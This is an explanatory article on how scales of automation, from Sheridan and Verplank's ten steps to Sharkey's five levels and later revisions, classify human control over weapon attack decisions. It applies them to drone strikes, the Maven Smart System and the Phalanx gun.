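# Levels of human supervisory control for decisions to attack

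## Supervisory control, the ten-step scale and the decision to attack

Armed forces use computers to find targets, rank them, steer weapons towards them and, in some systems, choose the moment of firing. Anyone who buys, approves or objects to such a system has to work out how much a person takes part in the decision to attack, and whether that is enough. Engineers had been measuring the person's share for decades before diplomats took up the subject. They usually use a scale of automation, a ranked list that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the best-known scale in 1978 for underwater robots, and writers on weapons have since borrowed it.

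"Attack" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is a term from international humanitarian law, which regulates how parties to a war may fight, and *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) distinguishes it from operational and strategic planning. A general's order to open an offensive counts as planning, while the decision to hit a particular truck, building or radar is an attack decision. Most of the argument about human control concerns decisions of this size.

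### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person directs or monitors a process that a computer carries out. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that the operator deals with the computer only from time to time, receiving feedback and sending commands, and the computer does the rest. They name the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Patriot air-defence missile as systems whose operators already steer less and plan and decide more.

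Sheridan developed his scale while working on teleoperators, vehicles or mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. According to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory developing its own arm for a submersible, the Office of Naval Research sponsored his studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Divers were already working near the limit of safe depth, remote arms were clumsier than human hands, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed without human help. The MIT group therefore proposed giving the arm a modest amount of computing and leaving planning and judgment to the person. It expected good communication between person and machine to matter more as computers improved.

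In one of the group's designs, an operator could program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by placing the gripper on the nut, pressing a button to record the position, and entering a few commands to grip, turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the program treated the nut as still attached and turned it again. If it met less, the program stopped and returned control to the operator, who could also interrupt at any time by moving the control stick or pressing a stop button. The operator thus chose the nut and left the program to determine after each turn whether it was off.

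The group said that a person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when the person hands the whole task over until it is finished or interrupted. Many modern weapons work by traded control, at least after launch. Traded control also creates an unusual job. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

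### The ten steps

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how an operator's control of teleoperators varies with the degree of automation in tasks such as searching underwater and recovering objects. Its scale has ten steps.

| Step | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
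| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from the short list and carrying it out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking or leaving the suggestion, and carrying it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Vetoing in time |
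| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it | Receiving whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The largest change comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, nothing happens unless the person acts, but from step 6 onwards the action goes ahead even if the person does nothing. The Patriot has a mode on each side of that line, with the same missile and radar in both. Cummings and colleagues explain that an operator must approve a launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

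Steps 7 to 10 differ only in what the person learns about an action that has already happened. For a weapon, that information comes too late to help whoever was attacked first, but a crew that hears at once about a mistaken launch can switch the system off before it attacks again.

The wording most people quote, which the table paraphrases, is a later restatement. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, present it as Sheridan and Verplank's scale with modifications that Wickens and others made in 1998. The two versions differ at the bottom of the scale. In the 1978 original, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest steps describe a person who does everything until the computer takes over and executes the decision. In the restated step 1, the computer does nothing. A soldier who picks a target unaided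 and then fires a guided missile at it fits the original wording well and the restated wording badly, because the missile's computer does the steering. Anyone who calls a weapon "step 1" should therefore say which version they mean.

The scale is still used well outside defence. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software with which people and programs explore data together, applies it and identifies only five of the ten steps in real systems. The highest is step 7, in which the system acts and then informs the user. The survey also describes a system with modules at different steps, which makes it hard to give each system a single number.

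Shneiderman makes a more basic complaint in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. He rates the two separately and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. His argument partly applies to weapons. Software that merges several radar pictures and marks a hospital on the map is automation, and it leaves an operator better able to refuse a strike. But the trade-off remains for the decision to attack, because the attack either waits for a person's consent or does not.

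Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had already dealt with part of the problem by splitting a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each function gets its own rating, so a system has a profile instead of a single number. An air-defence battery might search the sky and classify aircraft almost unaided, leave the choice of target to an officer, and then guide its missile unaided. Cummings and Guerlain reasoned in a similar way about the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy wanted to redirect in flight, with as many as 128 missiles in a single strike. Finding out which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead for a new target was tedious and followed fixed rules, so they put it at step 7 or above. They wanted far less automation for picking the best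 missile among those candidates, since the controller might have information that the program lacked, for example that intelligence officers expected another target to appear shortly. The phrase "decision to attack" refers to the deciding function, but a person who decides using information that a machine has gathered and analysed still depends on that machine.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

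An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which a crew launches from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It circles for many hours, detects transmitting radars and attacks them.

The definition is one of several. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, reports that states had not agreed on one at the time of writing. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". Under that description, nobody can say whether a weapon is fully autonomous until they have judged the quality of the control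 over it. A definition based on selection and engagement alone allows the facts about the machine to be established before anyone judges the control.

A person still decides to launch an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, and chooses the time and place. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that launching such an attack remains a human decision, though the nature of that decision may change. An operator may select individual targets, or may make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on software to apply them to each target.

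Public debate tends to use fewer terms than the ten-step scale. A person is "in the loop" if the system needs that person's input to proceed, "on the loop" if the person monitors the system and can step in, and "out of the loop" if the system runs without real-time human input. A training card for British defence project teams, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, lists these terms along with "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. It notes that formal British and American doctrine does not use this language. The one exception it finds in US defence policy is the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

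The main criticism in the card is that speakers rarely define the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes the intercept. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the final approach.

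Defining the loop by the choice of target removes that ambiguity, but three labels are still too few. One operator might see ten possible targets on a screen, go through the images, report on each target, and pick one to attack. Another might see a single target and a button marked "approve". Neither weapon fires without its operator, so both operators are in the loop. On the ten-step scale, the first works at step 2 or 3 and the second at step 5. The first has to make at least some comparison and can turn to nine other candidates if one looks doubtful, while the second only has to press the button. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who later reduced the ten steps to five levels for weapons, also puts these two arrangements on different levels. Even the finer scales omit, among other things, how long each operator has to look and whether the right target was among the ten at all.

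### How people go wrong with a machine's advice

Both operators use a decision-support system, software that suggests targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. It is not an autonomous weapon, because a person must accept a suggestion before it leads to an attack. How much protection this gives depends on what the person does with the suggestions.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or missing something the machine did not flag. Cummings and Guerlain describe a strong form in which operators believe the computer's solutions are always correct, even when other data contradict them. They worried about it especially at steps 5 and 6, where a missile controller who had skipped the earlier reasoning might accept the computer's choice whether or not it was right. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error,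 in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice in favour of their own judgment.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program proposes 100 targets and 90 are correct. An operator who approves everything lets all ten errors through. An operator who distrusts the program and rejects 30 proposals at random will, on average, reject three wrong ones and 27 correct ones. Both operators work at the same step of the scale and are equally "in the loop", but neither adds any judgment to the program's. A person's approval is useful only to the extent that the person rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones.

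### The law and "meaningful human control"

Three rules of international humanitarian law apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take steps such as verifying targets and cancelling an attack that proves unlawful. These duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

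None of these rules mentions a degree of automation, so it was arguable whether the law already required a person in the decision to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, credit *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012, with starting the public debate over whether it is lawful to remove humans from that decision.

The phrase that came to dominate that debate, "meaningful human control", came a few months later from Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons policy and law. The organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British government policy, made the ban part of a broader argument that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, as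 it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), argued that armies had already deployed weapons that make the final choice of target, and that greater freedom of movement would make these weapons fully autonomous.

That November, Article 36 (2013) took the idea to Geneva in a memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which states discuss the subject. Article 36 argued that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not ensure meaningful control if that person simply presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Roff and Moyes later reduced the reasoning to two premises: a machine that applies force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses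 "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together, the premises rule out step 10 and a careless version of step 5. They do not settle the cases in between, and neither does the word "meaningful", which Roff and Moyes treat mainly as a sign that the concept needs further definition.

This vagueness was deliberate. Article 36 (2016) says that it always offered the phrase as a way to structure a productive debate, never as its conclusion. This worked rather well as a diplomatic tactic, and several states that had shown little interest in a pre-emptive ban were willing to talk about human control. But it also led speakers to use the phrase for different things. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that Article 36 meant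 control over individual attacks, and that others drop those words and leave listeners to guess whether they mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The difference matters in practice because a navy may control a missile battery closely by testing it thoroughly, maintaining it well and confining it to a strip of sea, while no sailor has any say over a particular launch.

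Governments have since added their own wording. The British policy quoted on the training card promises that weapons "will always be under human control". A later British policy paper, published alongside the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, has an annex on lethal autonomous weapons. According to *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, by the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the annex treats as unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners welcomed the admission that there is a limit, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

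## How ten steps of automation became five levels of weapon control

A promise of "human involvement" in an attack doesn't specify what the human will do. Sharkey and Brehm (2014) made this complaint in *Losing control of our humanity* about assurances the American and British governments were then giving. They wrote that "human control" or a person "in the loop" might mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission. Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics. Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36, whose phrase "meaningful human control" had entered discussions in Geneva three months earlier. They drew on research into supervisory control to set out five types of control over a weapon.

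### The wording, from 2014 to 2018

Sharkey kept the list and reworded its first two entries within the year.

| Level | February 2014 | Later in 2014, and in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human engages with and selects a target and initiates any attack | Human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack |
| 2 | Program suggests alternative targets and human chooses which to attack | Program "provides a list of targets", from which the human picks |
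| 3 | Program selects target and human must approve before attack | Unchanged |
| 4 | Program selects target and human has restricted time to veto | Unchanged |
| 5 | Program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement | Unchanged |

The newer wording appears in Sharkey's summary of a talk he gave in March 2014 to an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a different body from ICRAC. In the summary, published in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he credits the scale to his article "Towards a principle for the human supervisory control of robot weapons", in that summer's issue of the journal *Politica & Società*. He made the fuller case for classifying weapons this way in *Staying in the loop* (2016), a chapter in a book on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. He repeated the newer wording in *Guidelines for the human control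 of weapons systems* (April 2018), a short paper for the states discussing such weapons at the United Nations.

The February wording of Level 1 describes who does what. A person picks the target and starts the attack, and an observer could check both by watching the controls. Sharkey and Brehm also asked for "engaged human control", which required the commander to know the situation in the target area, take an active mental part in the attack and have enough time to deliberate. But they stated these requirements separately from the level. Sharkey made the person's thinking part of Level 1 by putting "deliberates" into the definition. In the 2018 paper, deliberating means slow reasoning that takes attention and memory and that stress or hurry easily disrupts. The paper's opening primer on psychology distinguishes this from fast, automatic thinking.

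After this change, the scale has no level for an attack that an unaided person makes without deliberating. Suppose a soldier sees a figure on a roof holding something long and fires within a second. Under the February 2014 wording he is at Level 1, because he selected the target and started the attack himself. The later wording excludes him from Level 1 because he did not deliberate, and Levels 2 to 5 do not apply because in them a program proposes or selects the target. This gap is a flaw in the classification, though it fits what Sharkey wanted from Level 1, which he calls "the ideal".

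The new wording also dropped the verb "selects", which blurs the line between Levels 1 and 3. If a program proposes a single target and a commander studies it for two hours before attacking, she has deliberated, as Level 1 requires. But the other levels name the program's part explicitly, so Level 1 makes sense only where no program has proposed the target, and her attack belongs at Level 3. The most workable definition of Level 1 combines both versions and requires the person to find the target and think it through.

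The change to Level 2 is smaller. "Alternative targets" implies that the operator chooses among them, and Sharkey and Brehm wanted the operator to pick the one likely to cause the least civilian harm. A "list of targets" could just as well be a queue in which the operator approves every entry.

Sharkey presents this as a shift from levels of autonomy to levels of human control. He argues that the shift clarifies the person's role, makes the chain of command transparent and makes it easier to hold people accountable. It also changes how some familiar weapons rate. A cruise missile that finds its own way across several hundred kilometres has a good deal of autonomy, but the attack is still at Level 1 if an officer found and chose the target after proper thought, without a program's suggestion.

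### Matching the steps to the levels

Neither the February 2014 article nor the 2018 paper sets the five levels beside Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps. Someone who has a rating on one scale and needs the other has to compare the wordings, which gives this result:

| Ten-step scale | Five-level scale | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Level 1 | No program proposes a target |
| Steps 2 and 3 | Level 2 | A program offers several targets and a person picks |
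| Steps 4 and 5 | Level 3 | A program offers one target and a person accepts or refuses it |
| Step 6 | Level 4 | The attack goes ahead unless a person stops it in time |
| Steps 7 to 10 | Level 5 | The attack starts without anyone's consent and without a period for a veto |

A step can validly be converted to one of Sharkey's levels only when it describes the choice of a target. Sheridan and Verplank wrote about "options" of any kind, whereas Sharkey's levels concern only targets. Cummings and Guerlain, who applied the ten steps to the Tomahawk before Sharkey wrote, put the routine check of each missile's fuel and warhead at step 7 or above. Converting that rating to Level 5 would misclassify a fuel check as autonomous targeting.

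Sharkey cites a 2006 study by Cummings as evidence about operators at Level 3, although the interface in that study was for allocating Tomahawk missiles and supervising them in flight. Approving a recommended missile may well lead people to make the same mistakes as approving a recommended target, but that is an argument by analogy, and the two decisions have different consequences for anyone near the target.

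Taken literally, step 1 describes almost nothing in modern war, since software processes a drone pilot's video before she sees it. Level 1 allows some computer help, because Sharkey requires the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and at any distance that takes sensors and computers. But it does not allow a program to propose the target. Level 1 is stricter than step 1 in one respect, because it requires the person to think.

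Level 2 merges steps 2 and 3, which differ in whether the computer lists every option or only a few. A control panel with eight valve settings can show all eight. A targeting program can list only what its sensors detected and its software recognised, so a complete list rarely exists and merging the steps loses little. But suppose a program detects forty vehicles on a road and classes six of them as rocket launchers. A screen showing all forty with the six highlighted and a screen showing only the six are both Level 2, but only the first lets the operator see that the six are in the middle of a column of refugees.

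The order of the list can matter as much as its length, but neither scale includes it. Sharkey warns that operators may just take the top entry of a ranked list. An operator who always does this is in effect approving a single suggestion, which is Level 3.

Step 5 matches Level 3 almost word for word. In both, the program makes a selection and a person must approve it before anything happens. Step 4 is the hardest to place because the computer suggests one option, but the person can accept or reject it and must carry it out if they accept.

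There is a reasonable case for putting step 4 at Level 2, because the person is still free to attack something else and no machine is set to act on a click. If an artillery officer's software suggests a building, at step 4 she has to telephone the battery and read out the coordinates, which gives her a minute to reconsider and the soldier at the other end a chance to object. At step 5 she clicks "approve" and the coordinates go straight to the guns.

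The case for Level 3 is stronger. Every wording of Level 2 involves several targets, which the person compares. With one suggestion there is nothing to compare, so the person decides only whether to approve it. The program has selected the target, as in Level 3. The officer is still free to choose a different target, and if she rejects the building, studies the area herself and chooses a command post that the software never mentioned, that attack is at Level 1. The same software can therefore be used for attacks at two levels, and a single rating for the system would hide the difference.

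Step 6 and Level 4 are nearly identical, and neither fixes how long the person has to veto. "Restricted time" covers the Patriot crew's 15 seconds and would also cover half an hour on a slow-moving patrol boat. Much of Sharkey's criticism of Level 4 is about haste, so it would apply only weakly to the patrol boat.

At each of steps 7 to 10, the program starts the attack on its own. The steps differ in what the person learns about the attack, but Level 5 does not distinguish between them.

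### The missing report

Reducing ten steps to five levels is legitimate in itself. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their scale to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. They never meant it as guidance for designers, and such a scale can take many forms. Sharkey wanted to know whether a person had judged the target before the attack, and above step 6 no one has. He also rejects every weapon at Level 5, so he had little reason to divide that level further.

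The differences between steps 7, 8 and 9 matter to anyone who has to operate or investigate a Level 5 weapon. Suppose a program launches a slow munition with a ten-minute flight to its target. If the program reports the launch at once (step 7) and the munition accepts a recall signal, the officer on duty has ten minutes to cancel. The conversion table puts this weapon at Level 5 because the program started the attack without her. In practice she is better placed to prevent a mistake than a Patriot crew in automatic mode, which is at Level 4. If the program reports only on request (step 8), she has to think to ask. At step 9 the program's rules determine whether she is told, and she can't use the recall signal if she doesn't know about the launch.

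Notifying a person of an attack hardly matters for short-range weapons, since the projectile arrives before anyone could read the message, but it matters a lot for weapons that fly or loiter for a long time. One of the five conditions for meaningful control in Sharkey's 2018 paper is a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. A person can abort only an attack she knows about, yet Sharkey's levels do not record whether she is notified.

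Investigators also need a record of what the weapon did. Wing Commander Guy Edwards of the Royal Air Force argued in the service's journal, *Air Power Review*, that "black-box" recorders would make it easier to analyse an incident involving a robotic system (Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*). He is probably right, but steps 7 to 10 grade only what the operator is told at the time, not whether a recorder exists. A weapon at step 10 could keep a complete record of its sensor data without reporting anything to its crew, while a weapon at step 7 could send a prompt one-line message and keep nothing else. If a munition blows up with its target, only the data it has already transmitted will survive. A Level 5 rating is therefore much more useful alongside a note of when the weapon reports, to whom, and what record remains afterwards.

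### Amoroso and Tamburrini's version

In 2019, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples revised the scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for ICRAC. They describe their version as Sharkey's with slight modifications, and single out Levels 4 and 5. They also use the February 2014 versions of Levels 1 and 2, which have "engages with and selects" instead of "deliberates" and "alternative targets" instead of "a list", so both wordings remain in use. Level 3 is the same in substance.

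At their Level 4, the program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can override its choices and abort the attack. Sharkey's version gives the operator a short period in which to veto each target. Theirs drops the time limit and no longer implies that the person gets a chance to consider each target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make two additions to Sharkey's Level 5. The program attacks on the basis of mission goals that people defined when they planned or activated the mission, and it does so without *further* human involvement. Sharkey's "without human involvement" is not literally true of any weapon, since somebody always builds it, programs it and sends it out. The revised wording accounts for this and still keeps the weapon at Level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute to the Dutch government the view that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage,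 but on their own scale, careful planning does not by itself move a weapon out of Level 5.

The effect of the change to Level 4 is clearest with Phalanx, an American gun system that shoots down incoming missiles. Sharkey and Brehm wrote that Phalanx, Iron Dome and similar defences detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, so their operators can do little more than switch them on and off. Under Sharkey's wording, Phalanx is at Level 5 because its operator has no time to veto a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini place it at Level 4 because a person supervises it and can shut it down. Which rating a government uses matters because Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow Level 4 for some defensive systems and Level 5 for none.

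Sharkey was also uncomfortable with the Level 5 result. In a footnote to his Red Cross summary, he writes that Phalanx and similar systems are "not fully autonomous" because they repeat a small set of programmed actions in predictable surroundings with few civilians, and because a person constantly monitors them, ready to shut them down. Most of these reasons concern the task and the place, which his levels leave out. The monitoring does concern human control, but his scale has no level for it, and the 2019 wording supplies one.

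Level 4 therefore becomes very broad. It now covers both a Patriot crew that can reject each launch and a Phalanx crew that can only turn the whole system off, so a Level 4 rating no longer shows whether a person could have stopped a particular shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly concede this in a footnote, where they accept that some defensive responses are too fast for human reactions. For such cases they suggest special displays to alert the operator to possible changes, for example colours that indicate how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. These displays might help the crew decide when to shut the system down, but would hardly help them decide whether to fire at a particular object.

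The revision also changes which levels are called "autonomous". Sharkey applies the word to Level 5, while Amoroso and Tamburrini also apply it to Level 4, for weapons that a person supervises. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover more levels on their scale than on his, unless the treaty named the levels it meant.

### Step 10 as the meaning of "autonomous"

Edwards uses the ten-step scale to argue that the debate over autonomous weapons is about weapons no armed force would want. He wrote in September 2013, some months before Sharkey's levels appeared, while working at the British Ministry of Defence's centre for concepts and doctrine, and he stressed that the views were his own. He argues that because "autonomous" comes from the Greek for self-governing, a system that a human has programmed or sent on a mission cannot be autonomous. He thinks most attempts to define levels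 of autonomy subvert the word. He makes an exception for the ten-step scale, because at its top "the computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human". He cannot imagine any armed force wanting a weapon that is autonomous in that sense, since commanders do not want systems they cannot control, so he considers fears of killer robots running amok fanciful.

Edwards makes a good case for plain language. People who hear "autonomous" do often picture a machine with purposes of its own, and "highly automated", the term he prefers, describes existing weapons better. But his reassurance applies only to step 10, while Level 5 begins at step 7. A weapon that picks a target, destroys it and then sends its crew a message does not ignore the human in his sense, and an armed force might want it very much. Edwards himself thinks that human approval before each shot may be untenable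 where decisions have to be very fast, and that people are more likely to oversee the system by setting its parameters. Sharkey would call that Level 5, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's wording describes it almost exactly.

Even the claim about step 10 is doubtful, because commanders can choose to launch a weapon that nobody can direct afterwards. One advantage Edwards lists for robotic systems is that they need little or no communication with their operators, which protects them against jamming and lets them work where radio signals do not reach. But a weapon that is out of contact cannot receive an order to stop. Even if its designers intended it to obey such an order, it behaves like a machine at step 10 from launch until contact resumes.

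British doctrine also set a high threshold for autonomy, though a slightly different one. It required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and Edwards thought this too failed to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that a House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 as "out of step" with the one that other countries generally used. They object that it defers autonomous weapons to some undetermined technological future. A government that adopts such a definition can truthfully say it has no plans for autonomous weapons while it develops weapons at Level 5.

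In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that weapons would "always, always, be under human control". Edwards says in an endnote that it is unclear whether human control includes setting the engagement parameters of an automated system. If it does, a weapon that selects and attacks every target by itself could count as being under human control once a person has set its parameters.

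## How to tell which level a weapon system is at

An assessor can usually place a weapon on the five-level scale by finding out what people and programs do when a possible target appears. This does not require deciding whether setting the weapon's parameters amounts to controlling it, which governments can dispute for years. Five questions, asked in the following order, are enough for most systems.

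1. *Which decision does the rating cover?* An attack involves choosing a target, a weapon and a moment, and a different person or program may make each choice. Sharkey's levels rate only the choice of target. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes fighter pilots who take off with targets that others have chosen and with the coordinates already in the aircraft's software. Near the target, such a pilot checks that the weapon has the right coordinates and seems to be working, and then drops it. An assessor who talks only to the pilot will learn about the release and very little about the choice of target.

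2. *Who nominates the target?* To nominate something is to put it forward as a candidate for attack. If people find the target themselves, the attack may be at Level 1, however much computing went into the pictures they looked at. A program nominates a target once its output amounts to a claim that a particular object is worth attacking. Software that draws a box around every vehicle in a video has only detected vehicles, but software that labels one of them "rocket launcher" has nominated it.

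3. *Who selects the target?* Selecting means settling on one candidate. If the program offers several and a person picks, the attack is at Level 2. If the program settles on one, the attack is at Level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the next answer. The assessor should look at the operator's screen at this point, because a manual may promise a list where the screen usually shows a single entry.

4. *What happens if the person does nothing?* At Levels 1 to 3 there is no attack, and at Levels 4 and 5 there is. The assessor has to start the clock when the target appears and not when somebody switched the weapon on, since every weapon stays idle if nobody ever activates it. A trial settles this more reliably than an interview: the crew leaves the controls alone and everyone sees whether the weapon fires.

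5. *How long does the person have, and what can they see?* The answer separates Level 4 from Level 5, since a veto that no human could use in time is not a veto. It also shows whether a person at Level 1 had time to deliberate. At Levels 2 and 3 it leaves the level unchanged but determines how much an approval is worth. An assessor should find out how old the information on the screen is, and whether the operator has any source besides the program.

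| Level | Who nominates | Who selects | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | A person, after deliberating | No attack |
| 2 | A program, which offers several targets | A person | No attack |
| 3 | A program | The program, subject to a person's approval | No attack |
| 4 | A program | The program | The attack goes ahead once the time for a veto has passed |
| 5 | A program | The program | The attack goes ahead, with no usable time for a veto |

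When people disagree about a rating, they often haven't specified which decision they are rating. An AMRAAM pilot, for example, is in the loop for the launch but not for the missile's final approach. Partly because of such ambiguities, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, concludes in *The End of the Loop* that the Department of Defense should stop judging AI by whether a human is in the loop. Naming the decision first removes much of this ambiguity, though some hard cases remain.

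### A drone strike

The term "remotely piloted" describes how people fly an aircraft, not who chooses its targets. Suppose a drone crew watches a farm for a day, sees men carrying mortar tubes into a shed, talks it over with a commander and a lawyer, and fires. People nominated and selected the target and had hours to think, so the attack is at Level 1, even though an autopilot held the aircraft steady and the missile steered itself.

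The rating changes if software finds the mortar tubes. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to do almost exactly this, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), because analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. If such a program flags the shed and the crew watches it for a day before firing, the program has nominated the target and the attack is at Level 3. If the program flags several sheds and the crew picks one, the attack is at Level 2.

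The second crew deliberated as long as the first, but it looked at that shed because a program flagged it, and it never looked at the sheds the program did not flag. Its day of watching belongs in the answer to the fifth question, where it counts strongly in the crew's favour.

A drone crew can also keep watching the target until the missile lands, which the fighter pilot with preloaded coordinates usually cannot do. Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge of the Royal Air Force, whom DiNapoli quotes on uncrewed aircraft, expects the person at the end of the chain to make the last assessment of proportionality. That person needs a current view of the target to make that assessment.

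### A target list: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of that 2017 project and is now much larger. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes it as a decision-support system. It gathers data from satellites and other sensors and highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. It then passes strike requests up the chain of command and sends approved targets to firing units. Analysts then use it to record the damage.

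By design, no attack happens unless people act, which rules out Levels 4 and 5. Choosing between Levels 2 and 3 takes more care because at least two people are involved. If an analyst compares six highlighted vehicles and picks one, and a colonel approves her choice, the attack is at Level 2, because a person selected the target and the colonel checked it. If the analyst forwards whatever the program highlights and the colonel assumes she has examined it, the attack is at Level 3, even though two people signed off on it.

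Newsmax also reports a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven weighing the available forces and "presenting a commander with options". Although this resembles Level 2, these options do not bear on the level, because the threat had already been found and the commander was choosing which weapon to use against it.

The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, and that Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Anthropic's language model Claude provided a "reasoning layer" inside Maven. A user who asks such a system which launchers moved overnight and gets four locations back is working from a list the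 program made, even though the user asked the question.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decisions. Europa Press' *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* quotes him on when to fire, and natoaktual.cz has a fuller version that also covers what to shoot at and what not to. If he is right, the strikes were not at Level 4 or 5, but his statement fits the other levels equally well. The word "prioritise" suggests a ranked list and so Level 2, with the risk that officers simply work down from the top.

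The published figures for Maven don't show what share of its strike options officers approved. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day of the war, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day. Both figures are minimums, several options may have concerned the same target, and planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets before the war.

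On that first day a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. He writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, and that press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated and the reviewer had nothing else, she could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. If somebody ignored a warning, the information was available but people failed to use it properly. Until the findings are public, an outsider cannot tell which level the strike was at.

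### A close-in defence gun: Phalanx

Phalanx is easy to classify. According to the US Navy description that Saxon quotes, the gun autonomously searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and judges whether it has destroyed them. A program nominates and selects the targets, and the gun fires unless the crew stops it within seconds.

That makes the gun Level 5 on Sharkey's wording and Level 4 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's, so anyone who rates this kind of gun should say which wording they used. The issue comes up often, since at least thirty countries have defensive systems that a person supervises, built for attacks too fast for a human response, according to an estimate by Horowitz and Scharre that Saxon cites.

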